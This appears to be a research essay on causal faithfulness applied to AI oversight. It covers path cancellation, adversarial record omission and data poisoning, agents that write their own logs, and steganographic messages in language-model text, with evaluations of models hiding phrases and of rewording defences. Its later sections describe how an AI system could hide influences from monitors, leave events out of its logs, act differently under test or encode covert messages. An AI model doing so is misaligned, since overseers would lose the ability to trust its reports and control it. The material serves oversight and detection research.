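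On this view, Cartwright and Hoover show at most that people often attempt selection. Steel doubts that homogeneity holds even roughly in societies, organisms and ecosystems, where researchers most need faithfulness. Steel grants an exception for gene knockout experiments, in which researchers disable a gene to see what it does. A second gene sometimes compensates for the loss. Because the animals come from genetically uniform strains raised under standard conditions, little disturbs the balance.

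Weinberger notes that a lack of homogeneity does not rule out near-cancellation, which depends on how much the strengths vary and how small a dependence the analyst can detect. Suppose many cities try to offset their new roads, and the net effect is zero on average but has a standard deviation of 0.05 between cities. An analyst who takes 1,000 samples from one city will detect a dependence only about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 samples from each of twenty cities, pooling all the data into one correlation does no better, because positive and negative effects cancel. But if the analyst computes a separate correlation for each city, the variance of those correlations will be about three times what sampling noise alone would produce, and a test for this excess will detect it about 95% of the time.

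Steel's doubt about homogeneity applies less to software than to cities. All copies of a released language model have the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, so no outside factor makes the path strengths vary from copy to copy. Steel also sets aside simple devices because people can inspect their parts without statistics, but a large neural network is both uniform and hard to inspect. However, the effect of one component on another in a nonlinear network usually depends on the prompt, so an evaluator can create some of the missing variation by testing many different kinds of prompt and comparing the results.

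### Weinberger's augmented models

Both sides of this debate discuss how probable certain path strengths are, but the strengths are fixed within any one population. To explain what such a probability could mean, Weinberger proposes treating each strength as the result of a further variable in a larger graph, called an augmented model. In the city, that variable is the number of police. A sociologist who estimates the effect of roads on speeding before and after the city hires more police gets 1.2 and then 0.8. In the larger graph, the mechanisms stay the same and only the value of the police variable changes.

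Suppose variable A sets how strongly roads affect speeding, and variable B sets how strongly roads and speeding affect deaths. If A and B are independent, any cancellation is a coincidence. If something coordinates them, they are dependent, and by the causal Markov condition either one influences the other, they share a cause, or the analyst is looking only at cases selected on a common effect of both. In the first two cases, speeding and deaths have a common cause that the three-variable graph leaves out.

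In Steel's example, the common cause is whatever makes speeding more or less deadly. It affects deaths directly, and it also affects speeding because the city considers it when hiring police. In the running example, the explanation is selection. The heating and sweating mechanisms jointly affected survival, so a scientist who studies only living animals is holding a collider fixed.

Standard methods already require analysts to include common causes and avoid selecting on common effects. Once they add the missing variable, faithfulness fails only if the paths cancel for every value that variable can take. The city could have hired no extra police, and better roads would then have meant more deaths, so roads and deaths are dependent across all the decisions it might have made. The same reasoning applies to the animals, because a population that includes those that died has no balance on average.

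A cancellation is necessary if it occurs for every possible value, and Weinberger thinks it reasonable to assume that no cancellations are necessary unless evidence suggests otherwise. Even a coordinator that always succeeds does not make cancellation necessary if it might not have tried. Weinberger accepts that faithfulness still fails in the original population, but the analyst should have been using the larger graph all along.

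### A coordinator that an overseer cannot observe or vary

Weinberger concedes that researchers often lack the variables they need. The larger graph helps only if the data include cases without cancellation. Suppose an overseer has pooled data from many cities, some of which hired no extra police and so have a net effect of 0.2. If these cities make up a quarter of the data, the average net effect is 0.05, which takes about 4,000 samples to detect. If they make up 5%, the average is 0.01, which takes about 98,000. An overseer who knows which cities hired no extra police needs only about 250 samples from them, which means about 5,000 samples in total if they make up 5% of the data. If every city in the data hired its police to cancel the effect, no sample is large enough to detect it.

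An AI system that coordinated its own path strengths could put its overseer in that last position. The augmented model would be faithful because "not trying to cancel" would be a possible value of the missing variable, but that value might never occur in the test data. This is a particular concern if the AI behaves differently under test. Weinberger's argument shows that the overseer's graph is incomplete, but the overseer would still lack the missing observations.

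An overseer who cannot vary the coordinator may still be able to change something the coordinator relies on. If safer cars reduce the effect of speeding on deaths from 0.5 to 0.3 and the city does not adjust its policing, the balance breaks as it did in the three-variable example, and about 340 samples would be enough to detect the net effect of −0.16. This works only if the coordinator does not notice the change or cannot respond before the overseer has collected the data.

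### Coincidences without a coordinator

Even if nothing coordinates two path strengths, both can be likely to take values that cancel. Weinberger compares this to tossing two coins that each land heads 90% of the time. Two heads is the likely result, but it is still a coincidence because nothing links the coins. If path strengths vary between contexts, further studies should eventually expose a mistaken graph, but that doesn't show that the first study was probably right.

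When the probability of cancellation is unknown, Weinberger offers two other reasons to prefer models that do not require cancellation. First, matching path strengths usually have an explanation, such as a common cause or selection, so we would normally expect a model to explain the match rather than treat it as a brute fact. Second, a faithful model predicts every independence in the data from its graph alone, whereas an unfaithful one also needs an assumption about the path strengths.

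Cartwright had objected to comparing models in this way, asking why a graph's structure should count for more than the strengths of its arrows. Weinberger replies that structure and strength already play different roles in the causal Markov condition, since the independences it implies depend only on the graph's structure. Weinberger admits that this does not directly show that faithful models are more likely to be true.

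This preference can be risky for a monitor. In the three-variable example, the false graph X1 → X2 ← X3 predicts that X1 and X3 are independent whatever the path strengths, while the true graph predicts this only if the strengths match so that the paths cancel. Both of Weinberger's reasons therefore favour the false graph. Weinberger recommends the preference only where we can rule out coordination and know little about how probable cancellation is, and says it offers little reassurance where failures are known to be common. The preference could reasonably guide which explanation an evaluator tests first, but it is a poor basis for clearing a system that may have an incentive to hide an influence.

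### What a coordinator needs

A coordinator that sets one path to offset another must know how strong the paths are and be able to adjust at least one of them precisely. An overseer can check for each of these requirements.

A coordinator needs data to cancel a dependence accurately. Suppose it estimates the links X1 → X2 and X2 → X3 in the three-variable example from a sample, then sets the direct effect to minus the product of its estimates. Errors in those estimates will leave a small net effect. If the overseer tests for dependence with as many samples as the coordinator had, it will detect one about 13% of the time, compared with a false alarm rate of 5%. With ten times as many samples, it will detect one about half of the time, and with a tenth as many, only about 6% of the time. An overseer therefore benefits from having more data than the coordinator could have learned from.

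Changing the level of policing can't always make the two paths cancel. After safer cars have reduced the effect of speeding on deaths to 0.3, the paths would cancel only if better roads raised speeding with a strength of 1.33. That strength is only 1.2 without any extra police, so dismissing all the new officers would still leave roads with a net effect of −0.04 on deaths. A city would be happy with fewer deaths, but a coordinator that wanted to hide the influence of roads would need some other way to act on the system.

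If the offsetting effect is off by 0.05, a correlation of about 0.045 remains, which the overseer can detect with about 3,900 samples. If the error is only 0.005, the overseer needs about 390,000 samples, so making the offset ten times as precise increases the data needed about a hundredfold. The table shows the largest errors that keep the chance of detection at or below each of two levels.

| Overseer's samples | Error that gives an 80% chance of detection | Error that gives a 10% chance |
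|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 0.031 | 0.0073 |
| 100,000 | 0.0099 | 0.0023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0031 | 0.0007 |

A coordinator that is unsure how well its actions work may deliberately cancel only part of an effect. The Banque de France describes a result from the economist William Brainard (1967) about a policymaker who knows an action's average effect but not its effect on any given occasion. Acting more strongly makes the outcome more variable, so a policymaker who wants to minimise the average squared error does best to undercorrect. If v is the standard deviation of the action's effect divided by its mean, the best choice leaves an average of v²/(1 + v²) of the original problem, or 20% when v = 0.5. In the city, this would shrink an original net effect of 0.2 to 0.04 on average, which takes about 6,100 samples to detect.

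Brainard's principle has exceptions. Dupraz and colleagues (2023) found that caution can be counterproductive if people anticipate it. Firms raise prices further when they expect a central bank to respond weakly to inflation. Drivers might likewise speed more if they expected weak enforcement, and the city would then have to hire more police than its cautious plan allowed.

A policymaker who doesn't know the path strengths can use trial and error instead. Weinberger's 2017 paper also describes a city that improves its roads, lets deaths rise, and then hires police until deaths return to their old level. In 2023, Weinberger called the earlier policymaker variable a black box and suggested that real policymakers often work by trial and error, much like a feedback controller. Deaths in such a city rise before the extra police arrive, which leaves evidence in the records, but an overseer who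 has only the final figures will miss it.

Selection requires even less of a coordinator. A developer could train a hundred versions of a system with the random path strengths used earlier, and release only the one whose output correlates least with some sensitive input. About one version in a hundred will have a correlation within 0.01 of zero by chance. The developer doesn't need to know why the paths balance or how to adjust them, but does need to measure each version accurately. Even a standard error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 samples per version, or a million in all. An auditor who sees only the released version is in the same position as the scientist who studies only living animals. Testing the rejected versions too would show that this kind of system usually responds to the input.

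## A data supplier that withholds records

A developer who trains a hundred versions and releases one chooses which system an auditor sees. A data supplier can instead leave the system unchanged and withhold some of its records. Variables can then appear independent in the records the auditor receives, even though the real influence between them is unchanged.

*Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest demonstration of an attack on causal discovery algorithms. A supplier holds true measurements that carry cryptographic signatures from their source, so an altered or invented value would fail a check, but the supplier can still leave values blank. A modeller infers a causal graph from what remains, and an auditor checks that the data are authentic and that the model fits them. The supplier wants one real link to be missing from the graph.

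### Why a real link vanishes

Suppose 1,000 patients join a drug trial and a random half of them receive the drug. Of the 500 patients on the drug, 100 get headaches, compared with 50 of the 500 others. The company then withholds 56 records of patients on the drug who had headaches. In the remaining data, headaches affect 44 of 444 patients on the drug (9.9%) and 50 of 500 others (10%), so the drug does not appear to cause headaches. Every remaining record is genuine, and the company has withheld less than 6% of the total. If it had withheld 56 records at random, the rates would have stayed close to 20% and 10%.

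Whether a record reaches the modeller is a collider, like survival in the last section's animal example. Analysing only the supplied records creates a negative dependence between the drug and headaches, which cancels the real positive one.

Randomising the treatment doesn't protect this trial, because the supplier chooses which records to withhold after seeing the outcomes. The modeller also can't count on having more data than the coordinator, because the supplier has seen every record that the modeller will test. Having more data would have helped against a city that had to estimate its path strengths.

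Gaps in data are common, and most ways of handling them assume that the chance of a value being missing depends only on values that are still visible. Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Data Gap*, cite a handbook's claim that 99% of analysts make this assumption, directly or indirectly. The assumption is false in the drug trial, and the modeller generally can't work out from the data why values are missing. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Missing Data* (2019) warns that the independences in the observed data may differ from those in the full data unless values are missing completely at random.

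Collecting more data from the same supplier doesn't solve the problem. Koyuncu and colleagues describe a theoretical result about full-information maximum likelihood, a standard method that fits a model to the values that remain. If the modeller uses it and wrongly assumes that the gaps are harmless, a supplier can choose a model and make the fitted one approach it as the sample grows.

### Three experiments

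The 2023 study tested deliberate omission on two simulated systems and one real data set, the Sachs data, which contains 853 measurements of signalling proteins in human immune cells.

| System | Missing data | Deliberate omission | Random omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables, simulated | 27% of entries | removed the link under every modelling method | never removed it |
| Six variables, simulated | 70% of rows in the two target columns | worked against one family of methods, almost always failed against classical constraint-based ones | removed it in some settings |
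| Sachs protein data | 13.9% | succeeded 70% to 100% of the time | removed it in some settings |

The three-variable result is the most convincing. The modeller's methods coped with random gaps and failed only when someone had chosen the gaps.

In the six-variable system, most modellers would ask about so many blanks. Even with that many, the supplier only reduced the link's estimated strength to 0.25. The method that lost the link discards estimates below 0.3, so an evaluator who looked at them before applying the cut-off would still have seen it. Constraint-based methods such as the PC algorithm test for independence instead. If the cause and the noise each have variance 1, an effect of 0.25 produces a correlation of about 0.24, which takes only about 130 samples to detect. This probably explains why those methods usually kept the link. Constraint-based methods were less robust on average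 in Stein and colleagues' benchmark, however, so the better method depends on what is wrong with the data.

The Sachs result matters because the measurements are real and a 13.9% gap in the records would not look unusual. But where omitting records at random also removed the link, the modeller's method was already fragile, so the supplier's skill explains only part of the success.

### Other methods and partial control

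The 2023 attack targeted a narrow class of models. In *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks*, Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2026) extended it to ordinary regression and to simpler ways of handling gaps, such as dropping incomplete rows or filling gaps with the column's average. In each of four public data sets, they chose one variable with a highly significant effect, such as median income in a model of California house prices. When the supplier correctly anticipated how the modeller would handle gaps, the variable always lost its significance. The supplier usually had to withhold between 4.5% and 18.1% of the variable's values, though one case required 40.2%. Random gaps of the same size never had this effect.

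Omissions designed to mislead a modeller who fills in averages mostly failed when the modeller dropped incomplete rows instead. A method called MICE, which predicts each missing value from the other variables, resisted the attacks best but still failed on two of the four data sets. Analysts therefore have reason to try several methods and treat disagreement between the results as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data are sound, because on a German credit data set the variable lost its significance in every combination of attack and method that Koyuncu and colleagues report in their main comparison.

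Checking the model's predictive accuracy may not help either. In a small two-variable illustration, hiding one coordinate of 8.4% of the points made a useful variable look irrelevant (p = 0.688) but lowered the model's accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

Omission can also create a false effect. Koyuncu and colleagues used records of 11,400 pairs of low-weight twins, in which the heavier twin was 1.61 percentage points less likely to die. Their supplier blanked about 7% of the values for the length of the pregnancy and the mother's weight gain, the only values it could blank, and left the twins' relative weights and deaths unchanged. Estimates from four methods then had the heavier twin 7.7 to 10.5 points more likely to die.

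When the supplier controlled half of the rows, the four estimates still ranged from 3.0 to 7.3 points. When it controlled a quarter, they ranged from −1.5 to 2.3, and three of the four still had the wrong sign. Mixing in some data from an honest source reduces the error but may not correct the sign of the estimated effect.

### Records that someone adds

Where nobody authenticates the data, an attacker can insert false records. Alsuwat and colleagues studied this threat to the PC algorithm in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks* (2019). Their example was a textbook Bayesian network about patients at a chest clinic. A Bayesian network is a graph without loops that also specifies how probable each variable's values are. In the team's earlier experiments with 10,000 simulated patients, changing three records removed the weakest link, and changing 114 removed the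 link from smoking to lung cancer. Adding between 3 and 74 records was enough to create various false links.

Their detection scheme starts from a data set the defender has already validated. When a new batch arrives, the defender reruns the algorithm on the old and new data together. If the graph changes at all, the defender sets the batch aside for a closer check.

An attacker could spread false records over many batches so that no single batch changes the graph on its own. The graph may then finally change when a harmless batch arrives, and the first layer would wrongly flag that batch. The second layer of the scheme therefore examines records one at a time. It flags a record if the validated model gives its combination of values a lower probability than it would have if the values were unrelated. Alsuwat (2024) later proposed a framework that measures how strongly the model connects each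 pair of variables.

The scheme worked in simulations, but it would also flag real patients with unusual combinations and real changes in the population. It offers less protection against withheld records. The first layer could detect that a link had disappeared if the defender had validated data from before the omissions began. The second layer examines only the records that arrive, which in the drug trial are all real. The withheld records were ones that fitted the true model well.

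An analyst can also calculate in advance how far a few added records could shift an estimate. Kim (2026), in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, starts from a list of plausible records and a limit on how many each source could add, then searches for the additions that would move the estimate most. One test used a study of 1,566 people in which quitting smoking appeared to raise weight by 3.40 kg over ten years. Adding 16 plausible records could lower that estimate to 2.06 kg or raise it to 4.88 kg. Adding 5% more records could reduce the estimate to about 0.04 kg.

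Kim's estimator gives extra weight to people whose treatment was unusual for someone like them, so a few such records can have a large influence. Capping the weights reduced the shift that 16 records caused in the estimate to between 1.12 and 1.21 kg. In simulated networks of hospitals or similar sites, strict limits on each contributor and site reduced the possible shift by only about 9% once the analyst had refitted the models. However, the limits also cut the largest site's share of the added records from 37% to 12.5%, so an attacker would need access to more sites.

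The audit measures vulnerability to tampering but cannot detect whether it has occurred. It also covers only added records, so a null result needs a separate calculation of how many missing records could have hidden an effect.

### Finding out what is missing

A signature on each record shows that the record is genuine, but not that the set is complete, as Koyuncu and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper. A count that the supplier doesn't control would help to detect missing records. For example, the trial's overseer might know from the enrolment list that each group had 500 patients, and notice that 56 records are missing from the drug group. If all 56 patients had headaches, the drug raised the headache rate by 10 percentage points. If none did, it lowered the rate by 1.2 points. The supplied data are compatible with any effect in that range, so the overseer should not report that the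 drug has no effect.

It is suspicious that 11% of the drug group's records are missing and none of the other group's are. But an even gap would not rule out deliberate withholding, because the supplier could make the two groups match by withholding some harmless records.

With an independent list of patients, the overseer can also choose patients at random and ask for their records. A sample of 50 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 56 patients whose records are missing. A missing record doesn't prove deception, but it gives the overseer a specific case to investigate.

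When the missing values can't be recovered, a sensitivity analysis can measure how unusual the pattern of gaps would have to be to overturn the conclusion. *Identification and estimation of the conditional average treatment effect* (2026) reports such an analysis for an effect on earnings. The analysis lets an additional variable influence whether a value is recorded, and varies the size of that influence across a wide range in both directions. The estimated effect stayed positive throughout. This is reassuring for gaps that arise naturally, but a supplier who picks records deliberately need not follow any pattern the analyst has considered. If the supplier has a motive to do so, it is safer to report the range of 1.2 points lower to 10 points higher.

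Koyuncu and colleagues also tested two existing defences in their 2024 paper. Both score each record against a clean validation set and discard those that seem least useful. On the California housing data, one restored the hidden variable's significance after discarding 30% of the data, but the estimates remained six to seven times closer to the supplier's target than to the true values. On a wine quality data set, the other failed even after discarding half the data. According to the group's 2026 paper, no defence designed for this kind of attack exists yet.

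A clean set is probably more useful as a direct test of the effect. In the drug example, about 400 independently collected records would give the overseer an 80% chance of detecting the link with headaches. The overseer should analyse them separately, because pooling them with the company's data would dilute the effect, as it did with the cities.

### Comparing reports with their consequences

A supplier might also misreport values that nobody has authenticated. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate the share of false reports without knowing which ones are false. The method works because a real change affects variables further down the causal graph, while a false report of it does not.

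Zapzalka and colleagues' main example is Medicare Advantage, a US programme in which the government pays private insurers more for sicker patients. This gives insurers a reason to exaggerate diagnoses. An insurer may also actually change patients' health, so a difference in the number of diagnoses is not enough to show misreporting. The researchers compare the insurer's data with data from a setting where nobody gained from exaggerating, such as claims that the government pays directly.

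Suppose that diabetes leads to two extra doctor's visits a year in the clean data, but patients whom an insurer reports as diabetic make only 1.5 more visits than similar patients without the diagnosis. If diabetes has the same effect on everyone, the share of false diagnoses is

(2 − 1.5) / 2 = 25%

When the effect varies between patients, the method averages it over the relevant groups. In tests on partly simulated and real Medicare data, it outperformed the alternatives, including a standard method for spotting anomalous records.

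The calculation requires that diabetes affects similar patients equally in both data sets, that the analyst has measured every common cause of diabetes and visits, and that insurers never hide a real diagnosis. The condition must also have a large effect on the consequence being measured. If diabetes led to only 0.1 extra visits, small errors in the estimates would swamp the result. If the insurer could choose which visits to record, the comparison would no longer isolate false diagnoses.

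People may also make a real change only to improve a prediction about them. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, distinguish changes that improve the outcome a decision-maker cares about from changes that only improve the prediction. In their loan example, a higher income may make an applicant more likely to repay, while more education may only correlate with repayment. An applicant who takes a course to impress the bank has reported nothing false, so a test for misreporting would not flag the application.

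### Logs that the monitored system writes

An AI agent that keeps its own log supplies the data for an investigation of itself. An evaluator who randomises a cue but relies on the agent's account of what it did is in the same position as the modeller in the drug trial. Randomising the cue is not enough, because the agent can leave things out of that account after it has acted.

Omissions can also be accidental. Suppose software shortens the logs of an agent's longest sessions to save space, and a cue influences the agent mainly in long sessions. The logs could then show little or no effect of the cue. An overseer should therefore ask what determines whether an event stays in the logs, even when they have no reason to suspect the agent.

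The best remedy is to have something outside the agent's control record both the cue and the outcome. If the agent works through external tools, those tools can keep their own numbered list of requests, which the overseer can compare with the agent's log, as the trial's overseer did with the enrolment list. If only the agent's log is available, the overseer may still be able to check its entries against their effects elsewhere. If an agent reports that it ran a set of software tests, for example, a real run should have used processor time. Zapzalka and colleagues' approach could then estimate how many of these reports are false, but it would need comparison data from a period when the agent had no reason to misreport. Such a period may be hard to identify for a system that behaves differently under test.

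Internal activations are less exposed to this problem when the developer's own software records them, because the model does not choose which ones to save. An outside auditor who receives only some of the activations from the developer still depends on whoever chose them.

An evaluator who reports a null result from such a log should also report who recorded the outcomes, how many events are missing, and the smallest number of missing events that could have hidden a worrying effect. In the drug trial, 56 missing events were enough to hide a doubling of the headache rate.

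## Messages hidden in ordinary text

Anyone with a complete list of records can catch a supplier who withholds some, but a sender who encrypts a message can hand over every record without creating any dependence between the message and what an overseer reads.

The simplest case has three bits. M is the message. K is a key, which the sender chooses by tossing a fair coin and shares only with the receiver. C is the bit that the sender publishes:

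C = M XOR K

XOR, or exclusive-or, gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The receiver, who knows K, recovers the message as C XOR K. If each message bit has a fresh key bit, this is the one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break without the key.

### An exact independence from a coin toss

If M is 0, C equals K, and if M is 1, C is the opposite of K. Either way, C is 1 with probability 1/2, so it is independent of M, however often the sender's messages are 0 or 1. If the messages are evenly split, C is also independent of K. Yet M and K together determine C. This engineered independence violates causal faithfulness, because arrows run from both M and K to C.

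M raises C when the key K is 0 and lowers it when K is 1. K is a fair coin, so these effects cancel on average, even though M has only one path to C. No test on M and C alone can detect the effect, because C has the same distribution for both values of M. Averaging over the phases of a predator and prey system can also hide an effect, but a test on squared values could still find the dependence.

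A hard intervention on M does not help either. An evaluator who randomised M and recorded only C would find no effect at any sample size, even though changing M would have flipped every published bit. Holding K fixed or intervening jointly on M and K would reveal the effect at once, but both require access to the key.

An analyst who had measured all three bits could at least tell that something was wrong. The PC algorithm would delete every line, because each pair of bits is independent. The resulting empty graph implies that M and C stay independent when K is held fixed, but they become dependent.

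The sender needs neither the path strengths that the city had to know nor the feedback that a thermostat receives. But the coin has to be fair. Suppose K is 1 with probability 0.6 and the messages are evenly split. C then matches M 40% of the time and differs 60% of the time, so their correlation is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which takes about 200 samples to detect. If the probability is 0.501, the correlation shrinks to −0.002 and the overseer needs about two million samples. Each sample must include M, which an overseer will rarely know if the message is secret.

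Using a key bit twice is also a mistake. The key cancels out, so the two published bits match exactly when the two message bits match.

### How much an observer can detect

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in something that looks ordinary, so that an observer does not realise the message exists. The usual illustration is two prisoners who plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. A stream of random bits would look suspicious in most settings, and Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, remarks that no warden would let the prisoners exchange one-time pad messages, however secure the cipher.

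Cachin's criterion, first presented in 1998, treats the warden's task as a statistical test between two explanations of a text. Let P(x) be the probability of text x among ordinary texts, and Q(x) its probability among texts that carry a message. The relative entropy between them, measured in bits, is

D = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

D is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If D is at most ε, the method of hiding messages is ε-secure.

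This one number limits every observer, because no way of processing the texts can increase their relative entropy. The limit applies equally to a careful reader, a statistical test and a trained detector. Consider an observer who never raises a false alarm but misses a message with probability β. Sorting texts into "flagged" and "not flagged" is a form of processing. Ordinary texts end up unflagged with probability 1, and message-carrying texts with probability β, so the relative entropy after sorting is log₂(1/β). This cannot exceed ε, which gives

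β ≥ 2^(−ε)

For ε = 0.01, an observer who accepts no false alarms misses the message at least 99.3% of the time. Accepting false alarms on 5% of ordinary texts helps very little, since the observer can then catch at most about 8% of the messages.

A sender who keeps writing becomes easier to detect, because the relative entropies of independent texts add up. Over 1,000 texts with ε = 0.01 each, the total is 10 bits. If the observer judges all the texts together, the lower limit on the chance of missing the messages falls to 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. An actual observer may miss them more often. However, Cachin applies Stein's lemma, which shows that for a fixed rate of false alarms, the best test's chance of a miss eventually halves with about every 100 further texts.

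An overseer who judges each text separately and discards it gives up this advantage. The sender can respond with smaller deviations from ordinary text. For small deviations, relative entropy grows with the square of the deviation, so halving the deviation lets the sender write about four times as many texts at the same risk of detection.

The best test compares each text's probability under P and Q, so the observer has to know both distributions. These distributions may depend on circumstances, such as the news or the local weather, and Cachin extends the definition to cover this. A letter about sunshine could stand out on a rainy day even if such letters are common over the year.

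### Perfect security and what it requires

If ε is zero, an observer without the key can do no better than guess, however many texts they see. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota et al., 2022) proves that a method achieves this if and only if it comes from a coupling. A coupling is a joint distribution of two quantities that leaves the distribution of each one unchanged. For example, two fair coins glued together always match, but each is still fair.

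In steganography, the choice of ordinary text depends on an encrypted message, which looks like random bits. The text still has the same distribution as it would if nobody had hidden anything. Since encryption makes the bits independent of the original message, the published text is independent of it too. The one-time pad's independence thus extends from single bits to whole paragraphs of natural language.

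Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested a method based on this theorem by hiding 80-bit strings in the output of GPT-2, an early language model, and of models that generate speech and images. The relative entropy they measured was no larger than the computer's rounding error. Three earlier methods produced relative entropies many orders of magnitude larger on the same content.

The guarantee requires that the sender and receiver have exchanged a key in secret and know the exact distribution of ordinary content, and that the observer reads the text without altering it. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2008) shows that some assumptions about ordinary content are unavoidable, but that concealment does not require a key if the hidden content already looks like random noise. Without a key, though, anyone who knows the method can extract that content.

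Actual software may also fall short of the theorem. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) reports that the 2022 method makes some errors in recovering bits and is too slow to be practical with a language model's full vocabulary. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that found statistical traces in implementations of theoretically secure methods. The limited precision of computer arithmetic is one source of these traces.

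A more basic difficulty is that overseers of language models rarely know what ordinary text looks like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that to learn the distribution of a model's reasoning without hidden content, an overseer must already know which samples contain none. Another model's reasoning may not be a good substitute, because normal reasoning varies considerably between models and with how they were trained. OpenAI's model o3 has produced reasoning with very odd word choices, but Anwar and colleagues consider it unclear whether these were harmless or an attempt at encoding.

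An AI sender would face its own difficulties, especially in keeping a secret from its developer. Two copies of one model share their weights, but the developer has the weights too. The copies could in principle use something in the weights as a key that the developer does not know how to read. Most evaluations measure whether models can follow a rule that someone gives them, which does not establish whether current models can find and use such a key.

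### What language models can conceal

In 2025, evaluators found that models could reason in simple codes when instructed to, but did worse on more complex tasks. In early 2026, Anwar and colleagues therefore described these abilities as nascent. Results from October 2026 are much stronger, at least for short messages.

Tailor and colleagues gave each of three models an everyday request, a private phrase of one to four words and a rule for encoding it. The model had to answer the request normally while hiding the phrase in its answer. A second instance of the same model then tried to recover the phrase from the answer and the rule. Each model wrote 2,400 answers, 400 for each of six rules. The researchers also wrote a program that was given the phrase and searched each answer for its encoded form. They extended the program after examining the answers.

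| Model | Phrases the receiver recovered | Texts in which the first program found the phrase | Texts in which the extended program found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,270 (53%) | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,411 (59%) | about 46.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2,140 (89%) | 42.8% | 71.0% |

All three are small models by their developers' standards, so the strongest current models can probably do better. But a high recovery rate doesn't show that the messages would have escaped notice. Some answers contained a visibly encoded string, and a few included the phrase itself. The researchers also gave both sides the rule, so the results are weak evidence of whether two copies could agree on a rule unaided or would try to.

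A search for hidden messages that finds nothing rules out only the patterns it covers. Gemini ranked last of the three models with the original program and first with the extended one, although the texts were the same. Across the three models, the extended program found the phrase in 706 texts in patterns that the instructions had not specified. These matches were probably not accidents, since the added searches found nothing when the researchers looked for unrelated phrases in 1,500 texts. Even the extended program could not account for 946 of the successful recoveries.

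Asking another model to read the text has a similar weakness. In one test, three models received the same rule and read 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini. Gemini recovered 157 hidden phrases, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. In a separate test on 72 of Gemini's texts, explaining where to look raised Claude's score from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. Without that explanation, an overseer relying on Claude or GPT would have concluded that most of the texts contained no hidden phrase.

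Signs of a hidden channel may be easier to find inside the model than in its text. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) trained five open models to carry a 32-bit secret in their answers. Benchmark scores changed little, but probes of internal activations distinguished all five from the originals. This approach also has theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, classifiers can be given backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

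### Rewording text in transit

An overseer who controls the channel can disrupt a hidden message without detecting it. Another model can reword each text before it reaches the receiver, which breaks the condition that text arrives unaltered. Rewording can also serve as a causal test because it is meant to preserve the content. If the receiver then performs worse, the exact wording may have mattered.

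Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used a test of this kind to check whether reinforcement learning taught a model to encode its reasoning. The company collects reasoning from the trained model and has another model reword it. It then trains one copy of the original base model on the unaltered reasoning and another on the reworded version. If the copy trained on the unaltered reasoning performs better, that is evidence of encoded content. In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other leading developer that had publicly reported evaluations to rule out encoded reasoning.

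If both copies perform equally well, the text may have had no encoded content, the rewording may have failed to remove it, or the base model may have been unable to learn the code from the examples. Anwar and colleagues tested how often rewording fails, using summaries of loan applications. Each summary contained a hidden signal of the applicant's nationality, which determined the correct decision. A reader who knew only the finances could be right about 70% of the time. The researchers trained models to use six signals, two each based on formatting, wording and meaning, and had another model reword 1,000 summaries per signal, either mildly or aggressively.

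| Where the signal was | Correct decisions before rewording | After mild rewording | After aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96% | 61%, 74% |
| Wording | 100%, 100% | 84%, 50% | 38%, 52% |
| Meaning | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |

Mild rewording fully removed only one signal, for which accuracy fell to the 50% expected from guessing. Aggressive rewording worked much better on signals based on formatting and wording, but hardly affected those based on meaning. This limit seems hard to avoid, because rewording that preserves a text's meaning also preserves any message carried by which facts the text includes or how it interprets them.

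Aggressive rewording also damaged 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the signal. In one case, annual expenses became monthly expenses with the same figure, a twelvefold error. On summaries without a hidden signal, aggressive rewording reduced the share of applications that a model correctly rejected from 67% to 59%. A drop in performance after rewording can therefore come from lost content as well as from a lost message. An overseer can estimate the effect of lost content by rewording texts known to contain no hidden message, if any are available.

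### Testing what the receiver does

The three-bit example suggests another approach. Suppose the receiver does what the decoded message instructs, so that its action is A = C XOR K = M. If the messages are evenly split, an overseer who sees M, C and A will find that M and A always match, although the published bit C, the only link between them, is independent of both.

If the overseer replaces C with a random bit, M and A no longer match, which shows that the influence ran through C. But if the overseer forces C to the same value in every exchange and looks only at A, it will see no change, because the fresh key makes A random either way. To see the effect of C directly, the overseer has to keep the key the same and compare how the same receiver responds to the original C and to a replacement.

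Tailor and colleagues made this kind of comparison by editing texts from which the receiver had already recovered the phrase. They left the instructions unchanged and checked which phrase each edited text encoded. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned the original phrase after 59 of 60 edits that preserved it, and the new phrase after 48 of 49 edits that replaced the whole phrase. They also compared 22 pairs of edits that changed the text to a similar extent, one preserving the phrase and the other replacing it. Gemini gave the right phrase both times in 21 pairs, so altered text alone does not explain its answers.

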